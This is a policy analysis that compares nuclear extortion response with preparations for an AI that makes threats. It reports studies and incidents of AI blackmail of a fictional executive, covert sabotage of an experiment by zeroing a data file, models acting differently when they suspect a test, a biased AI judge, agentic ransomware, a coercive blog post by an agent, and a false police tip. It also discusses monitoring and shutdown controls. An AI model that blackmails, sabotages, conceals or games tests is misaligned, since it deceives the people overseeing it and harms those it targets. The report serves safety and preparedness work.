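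The Seattle exercise exposed a problem that had also occurred in Mighty Derringer. Several agencies collected radiation data or predicted where the wind would carry the dust, and officials received conflicting maps, which could leave a mayor unsure which neighbourhoods to warn. The fourth exercise, in October 2007, simulated dirty bombs in Guam, Portland and Phoenix and involved about 15,000 people.

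Recent exercises have continued to focus on the aftermath of an attack or accident. In the National Nuclear Security Administration's Cobalt Magnet series, federal teams practise measuring radiation and protecting the public with state and local authorities. Exercises took place in Austin, Texas, in May 2022 and in Michigan in March 2025.

Prominent Hunt, another exercise series, rehearses nuclear forensics. For six days in January 2025, specialists from the military, the FBI and the National Nuclear Security Administration practised around Schenectady, New York. ExchangeMonitor's *Pentagon, NNSA and FBI do presidential nuclear exercise* (2025) reports that they were learning to gather evidence to help the president make decisions after a nuclear attack.

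None of these scenarios gave officials much practice answering a nuclear extortionist. Mighty Derringer did have a threat message, negotiators and a deadline. The government may well have rehearsed such cases in secret since then, but the exercises it has publicized mostly start too late for an extortionist's demand to matter.

### Did anyone fix the faults?

The equipment has improved most. The slow fax is gone, and the 14 regional FBI teams more than meet Duncan's request for a second set of equipment. Command at the bomb site is also clearer now that FBI technicians are mainly responsible for disabling the bomb.

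Officials were slower to involve local authorities. State and local agencies took part in the Indianapolis exercise, but several participants thought the agencies needed a larger role, and planners then left them out of the New Orleans exercise. During the real alert of October 2001, six years after the review, the White House reportedly told New York's mayor nothing. Secrecy was probably the reason each time, and better procedures alone would not remove it.

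The shortage of trained people that Duncan described also persists, since FEMA still expected in its 2023 plan that NEST would need substantial help within about a week.

Auditors have found that agencies do not always act on what they learn from exercises. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that FEMA had made progress with national exercises, but that White House staff and the states had not systematically tracked whether anyone fixed the problems the exercises revealed.

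Nelson's complaint about standards is the hardest to check. The blind tests on mock devices address part of Beers's criticism, but without published results, nobody outside the government can tell how often the teams succeed when they aren't told where to look.

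## Which response tools would fail against a machine extortionist

No AI system is publicly known to have threatened a government on its own initiative, so the nuclear cases apply to such a threat only by analogy. Each tool officials use against a nuclear extortionist depends on an assumption about the person making the threat, and some of those assumptions would not hold for a machine.

A machine extortionist is an AI system that threatens serious harm on its own initiative to get something from a government. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a ransom letter does not count, because the police can look for that person in the usual way.

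### Three situations

An AI might merely claim to have hidden a device in a city. It might use human helpers who build, carry or guard a device, perhaps without knowing whom they are working for. Or it might already control weapons or infrastructure, such as part of an electricity grid, and need no further help to do harm.

A bare claim would resemble the Orlando letter, but officials should doubt it even more because software cannot carry a bomb into a building. Direct control would be closer to the hijacking of Flight 49, where the weapon clearly existed. Some people in the industry worry about this situation most. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). That was a forecast, and no such takeover has happened.

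| Tool | Assumption about the extortionist | AI only claims a device | AI has human helpers | AI controls a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural profile | The wording reflects a person's background and intentions | Fails | Holds only for the helpers | Fails |
| Technical judgement | Serious harm requires scarce material | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Search | There is an object in one place | Holds | Holds | Mostly fails |
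| Render safe | Technicians can reach the weapon | Holds | Holds | Holds only if operators can cut the AI off |
| Ransom drop and arrest | Someone has to collect the money and can go to prison | Fails | Holds only for the helpers | Fails |
| Negotiation for time | Delay helps the government more | Probably holds | Probably holds | Unknown |
| Refusal | The extortionist is bluffing or reluctant to kill | Probably holds | Partly holds | Unknown |

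### The message and its author

Psychologists who profile an extortionist assume that the wording of a threat reflects the writer's life and state of mind. That assumption is already weaker for human hoaxers, who can use chatbots to write their threats, and it fails if no person wrote the message. If human helpers write or telephone, analysts can still profile the helpers.

If investigators knew which model had sent the threat, its developer could put copies of it through the same situation hundreds of times and count how often they carried out the threat, which is impossible with a human suspect. But small details could change the result. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved considerably more often in one test when the scenario gave it a different name. A copy might also recognise that it was being tested and behave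 differently.

Assessors also ask whether the demand makes sense. Jenkins presumed in 1979 that a group able to get a nuclear bomb would be organised enough to make rational demands, and that bizarre demands would come from disturbed people who had no bomb. An AI might be able to do serious harm and still make a bizarre demand.

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, has already extorted the owner of a database, according to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that the agent stole login details, encrypted and destroyed data, and delivered the ransom note. When one step failed, it was running a corrected version 31 seconds later. But nobody had kept the key to the encrypted data, so paying could not have recovered it, and the model may have invented the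 payment address, according to SecurityBuzz's *Inside the Extortion Operation With No One Behind the Keyboard*.

A person had chosen the victim and set up the servers, so the extortionist was not a machine. Still, the damage was real, and an assessor who took the senseless demand as a sign of a bluff would have been wrong.

The weapons laboratories' technical judgement would hold up better. To build a nuclear bomb, an AI would need the same highly enriched uranium or plutonium as anyone else, so officials could check for missing material as they do now. If the AI instead claimed to control a dangerous system, there would be no missing material to look for, but the engineers who run the system could find out whether the AI really had access and how much damage it could do.

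Nuclear assessors would also have to allow for an AI that is mistaken about its own powers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a trial in which 20 researchers worked with live agents for two weeks. In several cases the agents reported finishing a task when they had not. An AI might likewise sincerely threaten to use a system that it did not control. Assessors have little experience of threats that the sender believes but cannot carry out. For the same reason, it would be risky to accept an AI's word that it had given a system back.

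### The search and the device

Radiation detectors respond to uranium the same way no matter who hid it. If an AI claimed to have a device, or its human helpers had planted one, NEST would search as it does now. The helpers might make the search easier, because renting garages, hiring vans and talking to friends would leave leads for investigators.

Police would find it harder to locate an AI extortionist than a human one. Detectives look for a person in one place, but an AI may run as several copies at once, on computers that may be in another country. If the AI controlled a power station or a weapon, everyone would know where that equipment was, but network specialists would still need to find the computers issuing the commands.

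Bomb technicians assume they can get to the weapon and study it. They could do so with any device that a helper had left in a building, although they would struggle to estimate how likely the extortionist was to set it off while they worked. To make safe a system the AI had captured, operators would have to take control away from the AI. They might isolate the equipment, run it by hand or turn it off.

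How well a shutdown would work depends more on the equipment than on the AI. At Oak Ridge in 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission could shut down its research reactors with little disruption. A city cannot go long without electricity or clean water, so shutting off its power or water systems could cause some of the harm the government was trying to prevent. Officials would have to choose, as bomb technicians do, between acting at once and studying the problem first.

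### Ransom, delay and refusal

The ransom drop works because a human extortionist has to collect the money and does not want to go to prison, neither of which is true of software. The police could arrest a helper at the drop and might learn a great deal from them, but the arrest would not necessarily end the threat. An AI also might not be seeking money. The closest equivalent to arresting it would be shutting it down.

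Negotiators assume that delay helps the government, because an extortionist gets tired, makes mistakes and may be discovered. An AI doesn't get tired. The hijackers of Flight 49 had been awake all night when they set their deadline, whereas the agent in the Sysdig case worked through more than 600 steps in rapid succession. Delay would still help officials search for a hidden device. If the AI controlled infrastructure, delay would also give engineers time to regain control, but nobody can say in advance whether they or the AI would gain more from an extra day.

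Negotiators also assume that the party making a promise is the one that will keep it. If several copies of a model were running, an agreement with one might not affect what the others did.

Refusing the demand makes sense if the extortionist is bluffing or would hesitate to kill. An AI with no helpers that claimed to have a nuclear bomb would almost certainly be bluffing or mistaken. If it had helpers, at least one would have to be willing to plant or set off the device, so human reluctance would still offer some protection. An AI that controlled the device directly would not need anyone's consent, so its own reluctance would be the only restraint.

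Refusal also discourages imitators, and this may be true of machines too. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems made it behave better in tests. News of a successful machine extortion could also become training material and might make models behave worse, though nobody has shown this.

### Jenkins's limits on blackmail

Jenkins doubted that nuclear blackmailers could turn the power to destroy into lasting gains. Some of his reasons apply less to an AI than to a human group. He thought terrorists held back from mass killing partly because it would disgust their supporters and could split the group, leading someone to betray it. An AI acting alone would have neither supporters nor accomplices.

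Having no accomplices could make a threat last much longer. A group with a 5 per cent weekly risk of discovery or betrayal has a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year. If the absence of accomplices cut the weekly risk to 1 per cent, the chance would rise to 59 per cent (0.99^52). Both weekly risks are invented, and an AI would face others that a group in a farmhouse would not, because it uses computing time that someone pays for and leaves records on networks that other people monitor. An AI with human helpers could also be betrayed by them.

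Other limits would constrain an AI at least as much as a human extortionist. In 1977 Jenkins argued that terrorists could not win a homeland without giving their victims "a future set of hostages to retaliate against". A data centre would expose an AI in the same way, because it stays in one place and needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and staff. An AI that had won the right to keep running would depend on human cooperation every day, whereas a human who gets away with the cash may never need anything from the government again.

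Jenkins's point about enforcing a deal is especially strong when an AI demands not to be shut down, because the government could break its promise as soon as the AI gave up its threat.

As with human extortionists, this argument doesn't cover a single concession that nobody can undo. An AI that wanted a secret published or a set of files destroyed would need the government to give in only once. The argument would also weaken if AI systems could keep their computers running with far less human help than they need now.

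Jenkins did not have machines in mind, but he did write that threats might emerge "on a different organizational or mental plane".

### Tests of blackmail by AI models

The best-known evidence that an AI might make a threat comes from experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it that afternoon. It could accept this, object, or blackmail him over the affair. The highest blackmail rate for any model was 96 per cent. Each threat was private and aimed at one fictional man, and the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

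Those models are now old, and developers have since changed their training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that the company's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail because their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and hardly covered situations in which a model acts through software tools. Without that guidance, the model seemed to treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and to behave as an AI in such a story might.

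They then tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the company's principles and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

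A low score can mislead, however, if the training resembles the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like these and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. In very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with four newer models. None took the harmful action in any of the 48 runs. The researchers suspect that the published scenarios are now so familiar that current training teaches models to refuse them, and they call for harder, less public tests.

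Their result is also weaker than it looks. Only 24 of the runs tested for blackmail, and in at least half of those the answer was cut off before the model gave a final decision, though its reasoning had rejected blackmail so far. Even if all 24 count as refusals, the method used earlier for the record of nuclear threats gives an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the average blackmail rate. For any one model, with six runs, the bound is 39 per cent. One of the four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had also been trained on similar scenarios.

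### Newer tests, with less blackmail and more sabotage

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 leading models in new scenarios, usually with 20 runs per model. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. Its manager has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its internal states.

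Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a crucial data file with zeros, so that the experiment appeared to succeed but did nothing. It had reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the staff, who would restart it. It admitted what it had done only when the manager asked direct questions. One other model hid its interference once. The remaining ten models in that test never hid any in 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly.

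In these results, the models that wanted a different outcome mostly changed the work themselves or told people what they had done. A threat warns the other side, so an AI that can quietly get what it wants has no need to make one. Officials who prepared only for threats might therefore miss the more likely problem of an AI that acts without warning.

The experimenters warn that their rates don't show how often bad behaviour occurs in normal use, because they searched for scenarios that would produce it and adjusted them against particular models. Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models.

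### Do models know they are in a test?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that a low rate in a test may be falsely reassuring, but it does not prove that recognising the test caused the difference, since the two sets of runs could have differed in other ways.

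AI agents often suspect they are being tested in newer studies too. *Trilemma* (2026) simulated workplaces with five AI agents each. A model that reviewed the transcripts flagged 140 of the 350 agents for suspecting a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. It concealed its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the suspicion made little apparent difference.

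Asking a model what it believes can spoil the measurement. In an experiment reported in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told models to state whether they were in a test or in real use. GPT-5.2 said it was in a test seven times out of ten, but some models treated the question itself as a clue. The researchers could not tell whether the models had behaved well because they recognised the test.

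### A coercive blog post

The closest thing to a machine extortionist outside a laboratory is an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, though the stakes were much lower. In February 2026 it submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the program, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published an article attacking him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

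The attempt failed, although Shambaugh estimated in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. He thought a person might have told the agent to retaliate, or that it might have done so on its own, since it could edit the file that defined its personality. The programmer Willison (2026) judged the agent autonomous enough to have answered the rejection with a link to its own article.

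The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the article or read it before publication, The Decoder reports, though he had an obvious reason to deny it. Shambaugh, the article's target, had been unable to find him. The agent had its own accounts on a separate virtual machine, and the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company would have seen everything the agent did. The FBI could have demanded records that Shambaugh had no power to get, and would probably have found the operator much faster.

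### Objections to the analogy

Sceptics have good reasons to think a machine extortionist is a remote possibility. A nuclear bomb requires factories, rare materials and skilled hands. An AI without these would need people to do the physical work, and the police could look for those people. This objection is very strong when an AI claims to have hidden a bomb, but weaker when it already controls dangerous equipment that other people have built.

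Another objection is that someone can turn an AI off. A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop it quickly, which is far simpler than finding an armed fugitive. This assumes that officials know which model is responsible, who is running it and whether there are other copies. The Rathbun case shows that this information can be missing even when the agent is fairly simple and does not threaten public safety. People might also have to repair damaged or badly adjusted equipment after the AI is shut down.

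Another objection is that the word "extortionist" implies stable wishes and a plan, while a model in a test may only be continuing a story. The explanation Kutasov and colleagues give for the 2025 blackmail supports this view. The distinction is important for prevention, because better training could remove the behaviour, but it matters less to officials who have just received a threat, since a model that is only continuing a story could still cause serious harm if it has access to real controls.

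The nuclear comparison may also be wrong. The Sysdig attack looked like ordinary ransomware run by a human criminal, which police have long experience with. For the foreseeable future, a threat that seems to come from an AI will most likely come from a person who is either staging a hoax or using an AI as a tool. Investigators who decide too early that a machine is behind the threat could neglect the human suspect.

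### What carries over

Independent assessment would be at least as useful against an AI as it is for nuclear threats. The nuclear programme uses two teams that check each other. With an AI, one team could examine the model while another checked the equipment the AI claimed to control. Both teams would need records that the AI could not have altered.

Officials should be careful about using AI models as assessors. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its instructions. The other model had refused on moral grounds, so the correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86 per cent of the time when told that answering no would help train future models not to refuse, and 17 per cent of the time when the consequences were reversed. A stricter definition of obedience cut the 86 per cent figure to 7 per cent, mostly because the model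 then declined to answer.

Models from other companies gave the wrong answer in 1 to 14 per cent of cases under the original instructions. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to sympathise with, so other models might do worse on a different subject. A government that relied on one model to judge a threat from another could get an answer biased toward the outcome the judging model favours.

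A demand for proof would also work, and it might show whether the threat is real faster than it does in nuclear cases. Officials could ask an AI that claimed to control a pumping station to do something harmless that the station's engineers could verify. They have to specify harmless proof because an extortionist might otherwise prove its threat with an attack. Jenkins considered it possible, though less likely, that terrorists would set off one bomb without making any demand, to make the threat of a second one believable.

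A settled chain of command, which was missing at Oak Ridge, would also matter. With an AI, the power to act could be divided among the developer, the owner of the computers, the operator of the threatened equipment and the police. They would need to know in advance who could order the others to disconnect something and who could forbid it.

### Why the low rate of real threats may not

Many nuclear extortion letters have been empty threats because they are easy to write and fissile material is hard to get. An AI that already controlled dangerous equipment would not need fissile material to carry out its threat.

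The record also contains no threats from AI systems. The 350 human threats put an upper bound of 0.9 per cent on the probability that a typical human threat is real, but they put no bound on the probability for a threat from an AI system. Such a threat could be more likely to be real, or even less likely if badly supervised agents sent out large numbers of meaningless threats.

Anyone can sign a message as an AI, so the overall share of senders who can carry out their threats would be misleading. In an invented example, officials receive 10,000 messages signed by an AI. People sent 9,990 of them, and one of those senders can carry out the threat. AI systems sent the other ten, and two of those senders can. The overall rate is 0.03%, but the rate among AI senders is 20%.

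| Who sent the message | Messages | Real threats | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,990 | 1 | 0.01 per cent |
| AI systems | 10 | 2 | 20 per cent |
| All | 10,000 | 3 | 0.03 per cent |

An official who knew only the overall rate would expect any new threat to be empty, and would nearly always be right. But if technical evidence showed that an AI had sent the message, the probability that the threat was real would rise from 0.03 to 20 per cent. The wording could not provide that evidence, because people and machines can imitate each other. Officials would have to get it from the companies that run the models and from the engineers at the threatened site.

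## What governments have prepared for an AI that makes threats

By late 2026, several governments had specialists who tested AI models, and some had rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. None appears to have published a plan that names a commander and provides a team to send if an AI itself makes a threat. The table compares governments' preparations for the main tasks in responding to an AI threat with the American arrangements for nuclear threats.

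| Job | Nuclear threat in the United States | Threat from an AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | FBI field office | Police or FBI for the threat; several separate offices for reports from companies |
| Assess it | Two teams, coordinated from Livermore | The developer, perhaps with a government testing institute |
| Command the response | FBI at home, State Department abroad | Probably the FBI at home; no agreed leader across borders |
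| Send specialists | NEST | Company engineers and government cyber teams |
| Disable the threat | FBI technicians, with advice from the laboratories | Whoever runs the computers |
| Rehearse | Large field exercises since the 1970s | A few discussions of cyberattacks |

### What companies have to report

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

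The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice recommends reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15.

Fifteen days would be far too slow for an extortionist who allowed 51 hours, as in the example of the mayor's email. But the definitions may be a bigger problem than the deadlines. Most of California's categories require that someone has already been hurt. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI that openly threatened a city but had not yet harmed anyone might not count. Nuclear law is stricter because it makes the threat alone a crime.

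A developer that found such a threat in its records would probably call the FBI anyway, but it might hesitate over what counts as an emergency. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, points out that policymakers still have no shared understanding of what "loss of control" over AI means, even though California's law and the EU code both mention it.

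To get earlier warnings, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies in October 2026 that they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. It mentioned no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, which relays an Axios report. The task force also had no finished system for receiving incident reports. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building one, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

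The newest international arrangement is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies as signatories, though early news reports counted only six governments. The signatories committed themselves to information sharing and early warning, and described rapid alert systems as essential. Their wording is weaker on "AI control incidents", the category closest to extortion by an AI. They only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about such incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

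*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The complaint seems fair, since the declaration gives no telephone number, deadline or penalty, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Its most practical promise may be a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which an employee could use to report an incident that managers were slow to disclose.

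### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident on 18 July 2026 tested how quickly a government learns that an AI has sent it a false message. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description.

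The website gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms.

The model made no threat or demand, and a person at Anthropic had given it the task, so this was not extortion. But the message reached a public agency, and somebody had to notice it.

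The Philadelphia police's website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and police found it only after Anthropic told them where to look, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the incident, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

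Anthropic did not tell the State Department until 8 October that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public form. The department had processed none of them. Anthropic published its report the next day, after briefing the White House and notifying each agency involved. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

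Once the company started telling people, the public learned the news within two days of the police. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody outside the company knew about the incident. The reporting laws would probably not have shortened that delay, because a false tip that hurt no one falls well below their thresholds.

In Orlando in 1970, the police had the letter but there was no procedure to connect them with the experts at the Atomic Energy Commission. In Philadelphia, the company had both the expertise and the evidence, while the police had an unread message in a spam folder.

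The comparison with the Philadelphia case is limited because an extortionist wants an answer, so an AI whose first message went unread would presumably send another or try a different address. The case is therefore a harsher test of Anthropic's monitoring than of the police. But if a spam filter caught the first demand, part of a short deadline could pass before any official read it.

Monitoring is difficult because companies have so many records to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that, in a separate investigation, Anthropic scanned that many transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to real systems. One attacked a real company's website in four runs. If an automatic filter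 had wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 100,000, reviewers would still have had about 4,800 false alarms to read.

Anthropic judged that the models' misbehavior was narrow in scope. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. That is partly reassuring, but it also made the search easier than it would be for a model that hid its actions. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic was also judging its own models, much as the Nevada office judged its own team after the exercise Mirage Gold.

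### Assessment and command

A government that wanted a second opinion could ask the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation or Britain's AI Security Institute. Their specialists usually test what leading models can do, which is a different job from judging a particular threat within hours.

The specialists also depend on the companies for access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine new models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and officials cannot use it to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing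 AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Advance testing could still help in an emergency, since assessors would already be familiar with any model they had studied.

The FBI would probably take command in the United States, at least at first, because it already handles extortion cases. The Super Intelligence Force could then have a competing claim. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its other leaders include Michael. Its charter, adopted on 15 October 2026, started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The task force has commissioned a report that will cover "model control and accountability", but its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. So far it looks more like a policy committee than an emergency headquarters.

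In Britain, a lead department normally runs the response to a crisis, and ministers meet in COBR, the Cabinet Office's emergency committee. This system can deal with an unfamiliar threat without a special plan, but ministers would be learning about the threat during the crisis.

No comparable rule covers an AI that runs in one country and threatens another. A forum essay, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, raises the questions of who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and who would speak to the public while false messages were spreading. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, proposes preparing protocols that international organisations could activate without waiting for states to agree. It suggests the UN's digital technology office could write one for cross-border AI incidents.

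### Who can turn it off

The developers who signed the Paris Call promised to set up ways to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, this is probably the most useful commitment in the document. It does not cover a stolen copy, or a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. The signatories acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards from such models, but offered no way to recall them.

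Governments have less direct power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that procedure suits a dangerous product better than an AI that has set a deadline. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it, and the 2025 law has no such requirement. British ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a power they did not use even during the Covid pandemic. A court might uphold an order to switch off a data centre under one of these general powers, but lawyers would be arguing about the order as the deadline approached.

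RAND researchers examined three drastic options that would remain if an AI had spread beyond any one company's computers: using another AI to destroy it, shutting down the internet, and disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Two of these could do more damage than many extortionists would threaten. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a second-hand account, quotes RAND's Michael Vermeer as saying that the world is unprepared for a malicious AI distributed across the globe.

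### Plans and rehearsals

Research institutes have done most of the detailed thinking about AI emergencies. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to better protect model weights, and recommend better safety cultures and secure design. Protecting the weights matters for extortion because it helps ensure that the developer can shut down every copy of a model.

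*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. An emergency team could help only with the first kind. Preparation for the second kind has to happen beforehand, by restricting what an AI could attack. For example, a threat to a water company's computers is weaker if the company can run its pumps by hand.

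China has gone further than most governments in including AI in its emergency planning. It classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The guide is for companies that provide these services and does not itself give the government a team that can respond to a threat.

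The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to NEST's model. It called for incident response teams to have standards and technical capabilities for AI, including "fly-away kits" that they could take to an emergency. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises with AI companies on responding to attacks on AI systems, and used them to prepare a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. No government seems to have announced an exercise in which an AI makes the demand, so nobody outside government can tell whether the police, the developer and the threatened utility would reach one another in time.

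### A standing team for AI?

The best argument for an AI version of NEST is that governments have skilled people but nobody in charge of sending them, much like the Atomic Energy Commission just before the Boston threat of 1974. An AI team could start with much the same duties that General Graves assigned that November. Like NEST, it could save money by relying on volunteers, who would keep their jobs at companies, universities and testing institutes.

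The team would probably get more practice than NEST does. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that disruptive AI incidents may become persistent. The team could work on those between serious threats, as NEST does with sophisticated conventional bombs. It could also give officials an assessment that did not come from the company whose model was under suspicion.

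The main objection is that private companies own the leading AI models and many of the computers that run them. When NEST began, the American government owned the weapons laboratories, paid their staff and controlled the secrets. Nine companies from six countries signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. A federal team arriving at a data centre would need the owner's passwords, records and engineers before it could do anything useful, and it might have no authority if the computers were abroad.

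Volunteers from the companies would bring knowledge but also conflicts of interest, since an engineer might be asked to investigate an employer's model or see a competitor's secrets. Their skills would also go out of date faster than those of nuclear specialists. What a physicist learned about plutonium in the 1970s still applies, but a specialist who left an AI company two years ago might never have worked with the model making the threat. Sceptics could also argue that cyber teams already respond to attacks on infrastructure, and that a new organisation might mainly add to disputes over who is in charge.

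These objections apply more to a large field force than to a small permanent office. The office would need round-the-clock contacts at the major developers and cloud companies, advance contracts for access to records, and a few specialists who could check what the companies told it. Officials could test the idea cheaply by sending a mock demand without warning and timing how long it took to reach someone who could switch the model off.
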